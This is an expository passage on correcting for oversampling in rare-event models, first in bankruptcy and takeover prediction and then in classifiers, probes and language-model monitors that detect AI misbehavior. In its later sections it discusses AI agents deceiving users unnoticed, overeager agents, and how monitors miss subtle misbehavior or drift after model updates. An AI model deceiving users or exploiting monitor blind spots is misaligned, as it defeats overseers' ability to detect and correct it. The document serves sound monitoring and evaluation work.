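In Zmijewski's study, neither bias appeared to change the overall classification rates or the conclusions about which variables mattered, but both distorted the estimated probability of failure for individual firms. Skogsvik and Skogsvik add that the significance tests were stable at least when the sample had 40 or more bankrupt firms.

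These results are compatible because oversampling raises every firm's estimated probability without changing the order of the firms. Suppose 2% of firms fail, and one firm also has a 2% chance of failing. A model estimated on a balanced sample would give that firm a probability of 50%. A bank that uses this figure to price a loan will make a serious mistake unless it first corrects it for the real base rate with a known formula. If the bank only wants to review its 100 riskiest borrowers, it will select the same 100 with or without this correction.

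Firms are classified the same way only if the threshold moves with the probabilities. Many researchers left it at 0.5, so when bankrupt firms made up a larger share of the sample, more firms had predicted probabilities above the threshold, and the model seemed better at catching failures. In Zmijewski's results, the proportion of bankrupt firms classified correctly rose with their share of the sample, while the results for healthy firms were mixed. An overall classification rate can hide this shift because gains in one group offset losses in the other.

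### Platt and Platt's resampling

Platt and Platt (2002), in *Predicting Corporate Financial Distress*, considered Zmijewski's test weak because he had run only one regression for each sample size. They ran 50. Their data covered 86 suppliers of car parts, of which 24 were in financial distress but not yet bankrupt. A logit model with six financial ratios, estimated on all 86, correctly classified 92% of the distressed firms and every healthy one.

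They then kept all 24 distressed firms, removed healthy firms at random and estimated the model again. For each ratio, they counted how many of the 50 new weights fell within the 95% confidence interval from the full set. The table gives the range across the six ratios.

| Healthy firms kept | Distressed share | Weights inside the interval | Distressed firms caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61 | 28% | 97–98% | 92% |
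| 56 | 30% | 86–94% | 92.2% |
| 53 | 31% | 40–54% | 95.5% |
| 41 | 37% | 26–40% | 97.0% |
| 32 | 43% | 14–24% | 98.5% |

In the most balanced samples, fewer than a quarter of the estimated weights for any ratio fell inside the interval. The proportion of distressed firms caught rose from 92% to 98.5%, although the firms were the same 24 throughout. Platt and Platt concluded that a nearly balanced sample can make analysts overconfident in a model.

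Their warning about the catch rate is sound, but the unstable weights probably have another cause. In a correctly specified logit model, changing the share of distressed firms in the sample affects only the constant term. Palepu's correction for oversampling, described by Watson, relies on this property. Going from 62 healthy firms to 56 should multiply every firm's estimated odds of distress by 62/56, or about 1.11, and leave the weights on the ratios roughly unchanged. Yet for five of the six ratios, the average weight was already outside the confidence interval at that point.

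A more likely explanation is that the sample was small and the two groups barely overlapped, since the full model made only two errors. If removing a few healthy firms leaves the groups perfectly separable, a logit model has no finite best weights, and its estimates grow without limit. A handful of such runs could move the average far from its starting point. Platt and Platt also mention that they could not complete 50 regressions with fewer than 56 firms in total, which fits this explanation. Their results are therefore stronger evidence against estimating six weights from 24 positives than against oversampling itself.

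Distress wasn't rare in their data either, since it affected 28% of the firms even before they removed any. The experiment covers distress shares from 28% to 43%, so it provides little evidence about the effect of going from 50% to 1%.

### Palepu and the takeover targets

Investors can profit from predicting takeovers. Tunyi (2021), in *Fifty years of research on takeover target prediction*, notes that shareholders of target companies typically gain 20% or more when someone announces a bid. Because takeovers are rare, early researchers used balanced samples, as bankruptcy researchers had. The first study in Tunyi's review, from 1968, compared 50 targets with 50 other firms.

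The dissertation *The predictive ability of discriminant analysis to identify takeover targets* used a balanced sample of 71 acquired firms and 71 others and reached an accuracy of 73.9%. It also applied the model to 1,967 firms, of which 171 were acquired. If the model had been 73.9% accurate for each group, it would have flagged about 126 of the acquired firms and 469 of the others, for a precision of 21%.

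Krishna Palepu's *Predicting Takeover Targets* (1986) criticized the earlier studies for estimating their models on equal-share samples without correcting for the oversampling, testing them on equal-share samples too, and choosing their thresholds arbitrarily. Palepu also oversampled targets when estimating his logit model, but he corrected for it. He then tested the model on 1,117 firms, nearly all those available, of which only 30 became targets the following year.

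| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Became targets | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Did not | 601 | 486 | 1,087 |
| Total | 625 | 492 | 1,117 |

The model caught 80% of the targets, but it also flagged 55% of the other firms. Of the 625 firms it flagged, 24 were targets, a precision of 3.8%. Picking firms at random would have given a precision of 2.7%.

On a balanced test, the same recall and false-positive rate would have given a precision of 59% and an accuracy of 62%, which would have suggested modest skill. The model did have some skill, since it raised the odds of finding a target by a factor of about 1.4, but that improvement is far too small to produce a useful list when only 1 firm in 37 is a target.

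Palepu's threshold contributed to the number of false alarms. According to Watson, Palepu flagged a firm if its predicted probability was at least as common among targets as among other firms. Palepu reasoned that if share prices treat every firm as equally likely to receive a bid, then shares in any firm with an above-average chance are worth buying. The rule accounts for the market's beliefs, but it flags firms on very weak evidence. A stricter threshold would have produced a shorter list and missed more of the 30 targets.

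Palepu found that buying the 625 flagged firms would not have earned a significant excess return. Only 24 of them were targets. If each target gained 20% and the other firms gained nothing, an equally weighted portfolio of the 625 would have gained about 0.8%, compared with 0.5% for a portfolio of all 1,117 firms. The model would have added about a quarter of a percentage point, before trading costs.

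Most later attempts did no better. *Abnormal Returns from Takeover Prediction Modelling* reports that a British portfolio of predicted targets, which Powell assembled for 1996, returned 11% less than the market, or 4% less after adjusting for firm size. The paper argues that false alarms only partly explain this result. Targets tend to perform poorly before a bid, so investors who buy early lose money while they wait. Targets also share many characteristics with distressed firms, so the models flag a disproportionate number of companies that are just in trouble.

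The false positives were therefore worse than a random selection of harmless cases, and counting them understates their cost. Tunyi reports that some studies since 2010 have found excess returns when investors combine the predictions with further screening. This is plausible, since the screening can remove distressed firms that the prediction model flags by mistake.

### What matching removes

Altman's sample differed from the population in its share of failures and also in how failed firms compared with healthy ones. He matched the two groups by industry and size, so a model estimated on them could not show whether small firms fail more often than large ones.

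Suppose a country has 10,000 small firms, of which 2% fail, and 10,000 large firms, of which 0.2% fail. A researcher takes all 220 failures and matches each with a healthy firm of the same size.

| | Small firms | Large firms |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 200 | 20 |
| Healthy, in the population | 9,800 | 9,980 |
| Healthy, in the matched sample | 200 | 20 |
| Failure rate in the population | 2% | 0.2% |
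| Failure rate in the matched sample | 50% | 50% |

Small firms are ten times as likely to fail as large ones, but in the matched sample, failure is unrelated to size. Correcting for the overall failure rate of 1.1% does not restore the relationship. The correction would change every firm's estimated probability of failure from 50% to 1.1%, which is about half the true figure for small firms and more than five times the true figure for large ones. The researcher would need to know the failure rate in each size class and correct each class separately.

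Matching on one variable also weakens other predictors related to it. For example, if small firms tend to hold less cash, part of the predictive value of cash comes from its association with size, and matching on size removes that part.

Skogsvik and Skogsvik derive the usual correction formula on the assumption that researchers draw the failed firms at random from all failures and the healthy firms at random from all survivors. Many of these studies did not meet that condition. Skogsvik and Skogsvik report that about 70% of the studies in Zmijewski's survey used matched pairs, so the healthy firms in those studies were representative only of firms that resembled the failures.

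Firm size proved useful as a predictor. Ohlson included it among his nine predictors, and it received a negative weight, meaning that larger firms were less likely to fail. He also objected that nobody had a clear basis for choosing which characteristics to match on. Watson did the same with his British data, using size as a predictor and matching companies only by the date of their accounts.

Matching is useful for testing whether financial ratios add information beyond a firm's size and industry, because it is an easy way to hold those two constant. But accuracy on a matched sample is not a reliable forecast of how the model will perform on all firms. Paired test sets for AI detectors, such as Yang and colleagues' pairs of responses to the same request, need the same caution. They can show whether a monitor recognizes misbehavior when the request gives no clue, but they hide any tendency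 for some requests to lead to misbehavior more often than others.

### From company failures to AI misbehavior

An AI detector trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless transcripts will likewise overstate the probability of harm in ordinary traffic, where there is no particular reason to use a threshold of 0.5. Its ranking of transcripts can still be useful. AI developers can also apply Palepu's remedy by running the detector on all of a day's traffic and counting the alerts, much as he counted 625 flagged firms.

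Teams that build detectors for AI misbehavior usually don't know how many real cases there are, which in the takeover study was 30 targets. Courts record bankruptcies and companies announce takeovers, so a researcher who waits a year can find out which predictions came true and which cases the model missed. Altman could check the Z-score against 120 bond defaults three decades after he built it. When an AI agent deceives its user and nobody notices, no public record appears later, so a team that wants to estimate recall must search the cases its detector did not flag.

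Platt and Platt's data on financial distress are a closer parallel to AI misbehavior than bankruptcy data are. Distress has no official date, so the researchers relied on a consulting firm that rescued struggling suppliers. Most of their positives were companies that had called in the consultants, and the consultants confirmed the others. Anthropic's 52 real examples of overeager agents likewise include only cases that somebody noticed. Zmijewski's second bias is therefore likely to be harder for AI developers to correct than the first, because they know how far they have oversampled but not how the misbehavior that people noticed differs from the rest.

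In the same data, distress was also closely tied to private ownership. Of the 24 distressed suppliers, 21 were private companies, while 58 of the 62 healthy ones were publicly traded. A rule that called every private company distressed would have been right 92% of the time without using any financial ratios. Platt and Platt's model passed a blind test on nine further companies, four of them healthy, using private-company data from the consultants. That is some evidence that it had learned more than the difference between private and public firms, but four healthy companies are too few to be sure. AI developers who take their positives from red-team exercises and their negatives from user logs run the same risk, because a detector can score well by learning to tell the two sources apart.

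## Correcting detector scores for oversampled misbehavior

A logistic model trained on oversampled misbehavior overstates the probability that a case in ordinary traffic is misbehavior. If the researcher sampled at random within each class, subtracting a constant from the model's log-odds removes this error.

### Why only the constant is wrong

A logistic model, or logit, works with log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds that a case is positive. It computes them as a constant plus a weighted sum of the case's features:

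ln[p / (1 − p)] = b + w·x

Here x is the list of features, w is the list of learned weights, and b is the constant, or intercept. The simplest kind of probe has this form and uses activations as its features.

Bayes' rule splits the true log-odds in deployment into two parts:

log-odds in deployment = ln[π / (1 − π)] + ln[P(x | positive) / P(x | negative)]

The first part depends only on the base rate. The second compares how common the features x are among positives and among negatives. A researcher who samples each class separately at random leaves the second part alone and changes only the first:

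log-odds in the sample = ln[s / (1 − s)] + ln[P(x | positive) / P(x | negative)]

The two therefore differ by the same amount for every case. The weights describe how the log-odds vary from case to case, so a model fitted to the sample still learns the right weights, and the whole difference goes into b. Prior correction takes it out again:

corrected log-odds = log-odds − ln[ ((1 − π) / π) × (s / (1 − s)) ]

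For a balanced training set and a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the number to subtract from the detector's log-odds is ln 999, or about 6.9. It is zero if misbehavior's share of the training set equals the base rate.

King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, brought this result to the study of war, using 303,814 yearly observations of pairs of countries that included only 1,042 wars. They report that epidemiologists usually credit the result to Prentice and Pyke (1979), while economists credit Manski and Lerman (1977), who credited an unpublished comment by Daniel McFadden. Gruszczyński traces it back further, to a 1972 paper by Anderson.

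Bankruptcy researchers have their own version. Skogsvik and Skogsvik derive a formula that converts a model's probability p directly:

corrected p = 1 / ( 1 + [(1 − π) / π] × [s / (1 − s)] × [(1 − p) / p] )

In odds form, the formula divides the model's odds by ((1 − π)/π) × (s/(1 − s)). Taking logarithms turns that division into the subtraction above, so the two corrections are the same. Gruszczyński checks this on a seven-variable Polish model estimated on 40 bankrupt and 40 healthy firms. The model gave one firm a 60% probability of bankruptcy. If 2% of firms fail, prior correction lowers the model's constant from 0.79 to −3.10 and the firm's probability to 2.97%. The formula gives the same probability.

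The formula works on probabilities from any kind of model, including probit. A researcher can make the whole correction by changing the constant only in a logit model. The formula uses the same ratio of odds that converts a published precision to a new base rate, but applies it to one case at a time.

### Sixty failures in 100,000

Gruszczyński imagines a population of 100,000 companies, of which 60 are bankrupt. A researcher samples all 60 and adds 60 of the 99,940 healthy companies at random. A bankrupt company's chance of being sampled is therefore 1, and a healthy company's is 60/99,940. The correction is the natural logarithm of the ratio of these chances, ln(99,940/60) = 7.418.

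With the same numbers, suppose 60 of 100,000 agent sessions contain misbehavior, and a developer trains a logistic detector on those 60 and on 60 harmless sessions chosen at random.

| Raw score | Log-odds | Log-odds minus 7.418 | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00 | −7.42 | 0.0006 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | −5.22 | 0.0054 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | −2.82 | 0.056 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | −0.51 | 0.37 |
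| 0.9999 | 9.21 | 1.79 | 0.86 |

A raw score of 0.5 means that the session's features are equally common among positives and negatives, so the session's corrected probability is the base rate. Only about 1 in 186 sessions with a raw score of 0.9 would contain misbehavior, though that is still nine times the base rate.

Most of the useful distinctions are between scores very close to 1. If the developer stored scores to two decimal places, a recorded 0.99 would cover sessions with corrected probabilities from about 4% to 11%.

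The corrected figures are only as accurate as the base rate used to compute them. If the true rate were 6 in 1,000 instead of 6 in 10,000, the session with a raw score of 0.9 would have a probability of about 5%. In a separate paper, King and Zeng extended their methods to cases where researchers know only a range for the base rate, which produces a range of probabilities.

A correction can be checked on a random sample of traffic, where correct probabilities must average out to the base rate. Skogsvik and Skogsvik cite Zmijewski's results on 841 firms that he had held back from estimation, 4.9% of which were bankrupt. The bankruptcy model he estimated on a balanced sample gave these firms an average probability of 19%, while the one he estimated on a sample with 4.8% bankrupt firms gave 5%. A detector could pass this check and still give probabilities that are too high for some cases and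 too low for others.

### Moving the threshold instead

A team that only needs to flag cases can convert the threshold instead of the scores. Suppose reviewers want to see every session with at least a 10% chance of misbehavior. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by 99,940/60 gives odds of about 185 to 1, or a raw score of 0.995. Skogsvik and Skogsvik show that converting the threshold flags exactly the same cases as converting the scores. Mistakes arise when someone chooses a threshold based on real probabilities and applies it to uncorrected scores.

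Skogsvik and Skogsvik find this mistake in Zmijewski's study, which applied a threshold of 0.5 to uncorrected probabilities throughout. Zmijewski concluded that models classified firms more accurately when the mix of firms in their samples was closer to the population's. Skogsvik and Skogsvik argue that the balanced models would have been about as accurate if he had corrected their probabilities first.

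Gruszczyński recommends Cramer's rule, which sets the threshold at the share of positives. That is 0.5 for raw scores from a balanced sample and 0.0006 for the corrected scores in the example. The rule flags every case with above-average risk. It suits a researcher who wants to compare how well a model fits each class, but with misbehavior this rare it would probably send reviewers far more sessions than they could read. A better threshold depends on how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm.

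### Weighting the training examples

Manski and Lerman proposed correcting for the sampling during training by multiplying each positive's contribution to the training objective by π/s and each negative's by (1 − π)/(1 − s). In the example with 120 sessions, the weights are 0.0012 and 1.9988, so each harmless session counts about 1,666 times as much as each session with misbehavior. The model then learns deployment probabilities directly, including the right constant.

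If the true log-odds are a weighted sum of the features, prior correction gives more precise estimates from the same data. King and Zeng describe the difference as small. Wang (2020) proves in *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events* that prior correction keeps this advantage even as the share of positives approaches zero, provided the sample does not have far fewer negatives than positives.

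According to King and Zeng, weighting can do better than prior correction when the model has the wrong form and the sample is large. Suppose the true log-odds rise steeply with some suspicious feature and then level off. A straight line can't match that shape, and the best-fitting line depends on which cases are most common in the data. Weighting finds the line that best fits deployment traffic, while prior correction finds the line that best fits the oversampled set and then moves it down.

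When King and Zeng used weighting in their simulations, the usual formula for standard errors became badly biased as they discarded more of the negatives. White's robust standard errors, which most statistics packages offer, fixed this, and prior correction didn't have the problem. King and Zeng recommend prior correction for researchers who are confident in their model's form, and weighting with robust standard errors for everyone else.

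Prior correction is easier to update than weighting when the base rate changes. Skogsvik and Skogsvik observe in their bankruptcy research that a weighted model then needs re-estimating, while prior correction only requires changing one number. This matters for AI detectors because the rate of misbehavior can differ between products and may jump during an attack. Weighting may also work less well for large networks. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, cite earlier evidence that such weights have less effect than expected in deep neural networks.

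### Random selection within each class

Both methods require each class to be either sampled at random or included in full, a condition that many matched bankruptcy samples did not meet. Otherwise, the term comparing P(x | positive) with P(x | negative) no longer cancels, and the error varies from case to case.

In King and Zeng's medical example, a researcher compares every liver cancer patient at a local hospital with a random sample of Americans who don't have the disease. The patients also sought care, found the right specialist and took the right tests, so a model would learn to treat those behaviors as signs of cancer. The researcher could instead take the negatives from people who had the same test and turned out to be healthy. That comparison is valid, but only for people with similar symptoms who seek care.

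Some developers combine red-team attacks with ordinary user logs, or partly fill the training set with passages that an earlier detector scored highly. In both cases, a passage's chance of being sampled depends on its content as well as on whether it shows misbehavior. Adding a constant to the detector's log-odds therefore can't correct its scores, even if the developer knows the exact base rate.

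### When there are too few positives

Even with random sampling, logistic regression tends to underestimate the probability of rare events when it has few positives to learn from. Oversampling causes the opposite error. King and Zeng explain the underestimation with a one-feature model. With thousands of negatives, the model can estimate precisely how far harmless cases extend toward the suspicious end of the feature's range. But a handful of positives will rarely include the least suspicious misbehavior, so the model places the boundary too far toward the suspicious end.

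For a simplified model, with one feature whose weight is fixed at 1, they approximate the bias in the constant as

bias ≈ (p̄ − 0.5) / [n p̄ (1 − p̄)]

where n is the number of cases and p̄ is the average probability. When positives are rare, this is close to −1 / (2 × number of positives). With 20 positives among 10,000 cases, the constant is too low by about 0.025, which makes the estimated probabilities about 2.5% too small in relative terms. With five positives, they would be about 10% too small. These are minor errors next to a correction of 7.4 for oversampling, but real models also have to estimate the weights, and those estimates suffer as well.

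The usual prediction also underestimates the probability of a rare event because it treats the estimated weights as exact, although a wide range of weights may fit the data. Averaging over that range raises the probability. King and Zeng approximate the increase as (0.5 − p) × p × (1 − p) × V, where p is the estimated probability and V is the variance of the estimated log-odds. If p is 0.1% and the standard error of the log-odds is 1, the better estimate is about 0.15%.

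They measured the combined effect in simulations with one feature. They calculated how many times as likely the event was in a high-risk case as in a low-risk one. The true ratio was about 7. The table shows the average difference between the ordinary estimate of this ratio and the corrected one. A difference of 100 percentage points is a difference of 1 in the ratio.

| Cases | Share of positives | Positives, roughly | Gap in percentage points |
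|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.1% | 6 | 332 |
| 1,000 | 1.1% | 11 | 173 |
| 500 | 2.8% | 14 | 128 |
| 2,000 | 1.1% | 22 | 78 |
| 1,000 | 2.8% | 28 | 63 |
| 20,000 | 0.15% | 30 | 54 |
| 2,000 | 2.8% | 56 | 28 |

The gap roughly halves each time the number of positives doubles, whatever their share of the cases. The set of 20,000 cases has a slightly smaller gap than the set of 1,000 because it has about two more positives, even though positives are far rarer in it.

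Allison (2012), in *Logistic Regression for Rare Events*, tells researchers worried about rarity that bias depends on the number of positives rather than their share of the sample. At the same 2% share, 20 positives in 1,000 cases are a problem, 200 in 10,000 may be enough, and 2,000 in 100,000 are plenty. Twenty positives can cause substantial bias even in a sample of 100,000.

Discarding negatives to balance a small sample can increase this bias. In King and Zeng's simulations with about 28 positives, the ordinary estimates became more biased as they discarded more of the negatives, up to 90%. Their corrected estimates stayed close to the true values.

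The most widely available remedy is Firth's penalized likelihood, which adds a term to the training objective that pulls the estimates away from extremes. In a model with only a constant, this has the same effect as adding half a positive and half a negative to the data. Counting 20.5 positives instead of 20 raises the log-odds by about 0.025, which cancels the bias in the example above. King and Zeng found that Firth's method and their own almost always agreed to within half a percent.

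Firth's method also gives finite weights when the features separate the two classes perfectly, which ordinary logistic regression can't do. Perfect separation is common with probes because they have thousands of features. Allison mentions a common rule of thumb of at least ten positives per estimated coefficient, and by that rule a probe with 4,000 weights would need 40,000 positives. Researchers usually use a different penalty, which shrinks all the weights toward zero. It can produce a good ranking from few positives, but prior correction assumes weights that haven't been shrunk this way, so the scores may need recalibrating.

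The number of positives also determines how many negatives are worth using. Wang shows that leaving out most of the negatives barely reduces the precision of the estimates, as long as the rest greatly outnumber the positives. In the simplest case of Wang's formula, where the features carry almost no signal, using one negative per positive doubles the variance of the estimates compared with using every negative, while using five per positive adds only 20%. King and Zeng similarly advise collecting no more than about two to five negatives per positive if each negative costs money. Copying the positives adds no information, and Wang finds that it can make the estimates less precise.

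### Neural classifiers, probes and language-model monitors

Machine-learning researchers study the same correction as label shift, where the share of each class changes but the cases within each class stay the same. Alexandari and colleagues give the example of a disease outbreak, in which more people are ill but the illness causes the same symptoms. For two classes, their adjustment is the same as Skogsvik and Skogsvik's formula.

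The adjustment requires calibrated scores. If a detector is calibrated, then about 80% of the cases it scores at 0.8, for example, are positive. A logistic model with the right form and enough data is calibrated on its own sample, but neural networks often aren't. Researchers usually measure miscalibration by expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins of predictions grouped by confidence.

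Safety classifiers have high expected calibration error (ECE). *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found that several, including Llama Guard 3, made most of their predictions with 90% to 100% confidence, and that even the better classifiers had an average ECE above 10%. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), which included newer classifiers, the average ECE over seven benchmarks was 9.5% for Llama Guard 3, 13.8% for the 8B version of Qwen3Guard and 25.8% for the smallest Granite Guardian.

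Prior correction magnifies overconfidence. Suppose a detector's log-odds are all twice as large as they should be, so that in a balanced test, only 91% of the cases it scores at 0.99 are positive. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, correcting the raw score gives a probability of 9%, when the true figure is 1%. Expected calibration error (ECE) is a poor measure of this problem, because changing a score from 0.99 to 0.999 alters the ECE by at most 0.009 but multiplies the odds by ten, which would raise the corrected probability from 9% to 50%.

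The usual remedy is to recalibrate on labeled cases that the developer kept out of training. Platt scaling fits a small logistic model with the detector's log-odds as its only feature:

calibrated log-odds = a × (raw log-odds) + c

A value of a below 1 makes an overconfident detector's scores less extreme, and c corrects scores that are too high or too low overall. Temperature scaling, a popular alternative, adjusts only a. Alexandari and colleagues found in tests on image datasets that temperature scaling left systematic errors, and that methods with a term like c worked best when applied before a label-shift adjustment.

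Since Platt scaling is a logistic regression, the developer can apply prior correction to c. The s in the formula must then be the share of positives in the calibration set. The share in the original training data and the number of weights in the detector no longer matter. Platt scaling fits only two parameters, so a few dozen positives are enough by the rule of thumb that Allison mentions, although they must still be typical of misbehavior in deployment.

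Alexandari and colleagues also estimate the new base rate from unlabeled data. Their procedure adjusts every score to a guessed base rate, uses the average adjusted score as the next guess, and repeats until the guess stops changing. This is risky for rare misbehavior because small errors on many harmless cases can add up to more than all the real positives, so it is safer to estimate the base rate from a labeled sample of traffic.

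Nobody chose a sample share for a language-model monitor that was only given a prompt. Its suspicion score of 80 out of 100 isn't a probability under any particular base rate, so the team has no s to correct for until it has calibrated the monitor on labeled cases. Some monitors answer with a single word. *TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026) recovers a score from such a classifier by reading the probability it assigned to "safe" or "unsafe" as its first word. If a team can see only the answer, it can correct the monitor's overall precision but not the probability for an individual case.

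Recalibration may not fully correct every model trained on rebalanced data. *Tipping the Balance* (2026), a paper on predicting patients' risks, reviews evidence that balancing the training data makes models overestimate the risk of the rarer outcome. In one study it describes, standard recalibration could not fully correct this overestimation. One plausible reason is that some balancing methods create new positives by blending real ones, which changes what the positives look like as well as their number.

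### What a correction leaves unchanged

Prior correction lowers every case's log-odds by the same amount, so the ranking, AUROC and the best achievable recall at each false-positive rate stay the same. Platt scaling also preserves the order as long as its slope, a, is positive. A detector that ranks a harmless penetration test above a real attack will still do so after any of these corrections. Fixing the ranking requires new features, better training data or a different model.

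Correction can change the order of sessions when a team combines scores from detectors trained on different shares of positives. Suppose one detector was trained on data with 50% positives and gives a session a score of 0.9, while another was trained on data with 5% positives and gives a different session a score of 0.6. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the corrected probabilities are 0.9% and 2.8%, so the second session should come first in the queue.

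A threshold can also go wrong for reasons unrelated to the base rate, even when the detector still ranks examples well. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then updated the language model whose activations the probes read. In the worst of 18 tests, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, but AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a detector with a 15% false-positive rate can't have a precision above 0.7%, even with perfect recall.

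The updates changed the spread of the scores as well as their average, so subtracting a constant wouldn't have fully solved this. Shire and Kim instead ran stored harmless prompts through the updated model and chose a new threshold from the results. In the first nine tests, this brought the average false-positive rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. It required no new labels and no examples of misbehavior.

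### Balanced or natural training sets

If the share of positives in a training set affects only the constant, developers should be able to use any convenient share. Three recent experiments test how far this holds for detectors of AI misbehavior.

Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to recognize spam emails and dishonest answers. They trained some probes on equal numbers of positives and negatives, and others on the same positives with many more negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty). The table shows the average change from adding the extra negatives for the five best probes.

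| Test | Positives in training | Change in AUROC | Change in recall at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | 1–10 | +0.045 | +0.093 |
| Spam emails | 50–150 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| Dishonest answers | 1–10 | +0.055 | +0.034 |
| Dishonest answers | 50–150 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| Spam text messages | 1–10 | +0.012 | −0.031 |
| Spam text messages | 50–150 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

The extra negatives helped most when positives were scarcest, which fits Wang's result that using equal numbers of positives and negatives wastes information. They did not reliably help the spam probes classify text messages, which the probes had never seen in training. The probes may have learned what ordinary email looks like, which is less useful for judging text messages.

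These gains came from having more negatives, not from a more natural ratio, because Tyagi and Heimersheim weighted the training examples for their linear probes so that each class had equal total weight. A probe trained this way on 10 positives and 1,750 negatives has an effective sample share of 50%. A developer who corrected its scores using the raw share of 0.6% would overestimate the probability of misbehavior in deployment.

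They also asked a language model to write additional spam. Doubling the positives this way helped about as much as doubling the number of real examples, but multiplying the positives by 10 or 20 made the probes worse, probably because they began to learn the language model's style.

Chu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 to recognize unsafe prompts in Taiwan. They trained one version on 16,267 prompts, 7.18% of them unsafe, a share similar to that in a public collection of real chatbot use. They trained another on a balanced set of 2,336 prompts. On a test with 133 unsafe and 532 safe prompts, the first version had a false-positive rate of 0.2% and a recall of 94.0%, compared with 0.9% and 96.2% for the balanced version.

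The rates amount to one false alarm and 125 detections for the model trained on the natural share of positives, and five false alarms and 128 detections for the balanced model. Chu and colleagues suggest that the natural share helped the model avoid false alarms. But a lower share of positives in training should lower all the scores, so a model with a fixed threshold would flag fewer positives as well as fewer negatives. By the prior-correction formula, raising the balanced model's threshold from 0.5 to 0.93 would compensate for the difference in shares, but Chu and colleagues don't report results at that threshold. The natural-share model also had a slightly larger area under its precision-recall curve, 0.970 against 0.950. The choice of threshold can't explain that difference, but the natural-share model was also trained on seven times as many prompts.

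In both experiments, the developers had labels. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested methods that try to draw out what a language model knows without using labels. One of these methods, contrast-consistent search, takes the model's activations for a question followed by "Yes" and for the same question followed by "No", and looks for a direction that gives the two answers confident and opposite scores. Its designers intended it for balanced data.

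The researchers applied such methods to sequences of computer commands, some of them malicious, and varied the share of safe ones in the training set. When 99% or 100% were safe, no method that learned from those commands had an AUROC above 0.75. A probe was also trained with labels on a much easier task, judging which of two numbers is larger. It never used the command data, so the balance of that data couldn't affect it. It reached 0.87 on the larger of two language models but only 0.67 on the smaller one, where other methods reached 0.75 with a balanced training set.

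Results on math problems were less consistent. Training only on correct solutions made the unsupervised probes considerably worse, as the researchers expected, but training only on incorrect ones worked at least as well as training on balanced data. When the class ratio damages a probe's ranking of examples, as it can in this setting, shifting the scores can't restore the lost accuracy. The developer also can't rebalance the data directly, since nobody knows which examples are positive. Canavan and colleagues suggest labeling the examples roughly with a weak classifier and resampling from those labels, though any misbehavior the classifier misses would enter the training set as harmless.

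## When red-team examples differ from misbehavior in use

Converting precision and correcting scores for oversampling both assume that the misbehavior in a test set is typical of misbehavior in deployment. If red-team examples are easier or harder to spot than real cases, recall measured on the test set will differ from recall in deployment.

King and Zeng warn that researchers who sample positives and negatives separately may also select on other traits without noticing. In their example, the liver-cancer patients had all sought care. They suggest choosing comparable negatives, but this doesn't change which cancer patients are in the sample. A scan tested on these patients would have its recall measured only on diagnosed cancers, which may be more advanced than undiagnosed ones. King and Zeng also suggest measuring the omitted traits and controlling for them, which requires knowing what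 they are.

Red-team examples include only misbehavior that someone thought of, provoked and recognized. Test sets built from them therefore contain little misbehavior that is hard for people to recognize, which may also be hard for detectors to recognize.

### Overt and subtle cases

Suppose a detector catches 95% of overt misbehavior and 40% of subtle misbehavior. Red-teamers build a test with 100 positives, 80 of them overt, but in deployment 80% of the misbehavior is subtle.

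| | Overt | Subtle | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test set | 76 of 80 caught | 8 of 20 caught | 84% |
| Deployment, per 100 positives | 19 of 20 caught | 32 of 80 caught | 51% |

The detector misses three times as much misbehavior in deployment as in the test, although it catches each kind at the same rate in both.

Changing the weight of positives relative to negatives can't repair this. If the tester counts every positive w times, recall is 84w / 100w, which is still 84%. Prior correction doesn't help either, since it shifts every score by the same amount.

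Weighting overt and subtle misbehavior separately can correct the measured recall. Overt cases make up 80% of the red-team examples but only 20% of misbehavior in use, so each should count 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 times, and each subtle case should count 0.8/0.2 = 4 times. The detector then catches 76 × 0.25 + 8 × 4 = 51 of 100 weighted cases. This figure depends mostly on the 20 subtle examples, so its margin of error is about 17 percentage points, compared with about 6 for the unweighted recall of 84%.

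The tester also has to know how common each kind is in deployment. If a share q of the misbehavior is subtle, recall is 0.95 − 0.55q, which could be anything from 40% to 95% if q is unknown. The detector's alerts understate q because it misses more of the subtle cases. Of the 51 cases it catches in deployment, 32 (63%) are subtle, and using that figure for q would give a recall of 60%. The tester could recover the true shares by dividing the number of cases caught of each kind by the recall for that kind, if the recall figures from the test hold in deployment.

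No weighting can account for a kind of misbehavior that is missing from the test. If misbehavior in deployment were 20% overt, 50% subtle and 30% of an untested kind, recall could be anywhere from 39% to 69%.

*When lies are mostly truthful* (2025) found a drop of similar size with lies written by people. A language model that had caught 78% of deceptive statements in earlier research caught 35% when tested on accounts in which people had embedded lies among true details. Its false-positive rate rose only from 19% to 24%, so most of the loss came from missing lies. The texts also differed in other ways, but other fine-tuned models did no better on the embedded lies.

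### Spectrum bias in medical tests

Medical researchers have studied this problem for decades. *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases* (Elie and Coste, 2008) defines a spectrum effect as a difference in a test's sensitivity or specificity between kinds of patient or disease. Among the 1,781 women it studied, who had a cervical smear followed by a more thorough examination, the smear's sensitivity or specificity varied with the woman's age, the study setting and the result of a test for human papillomavirus.

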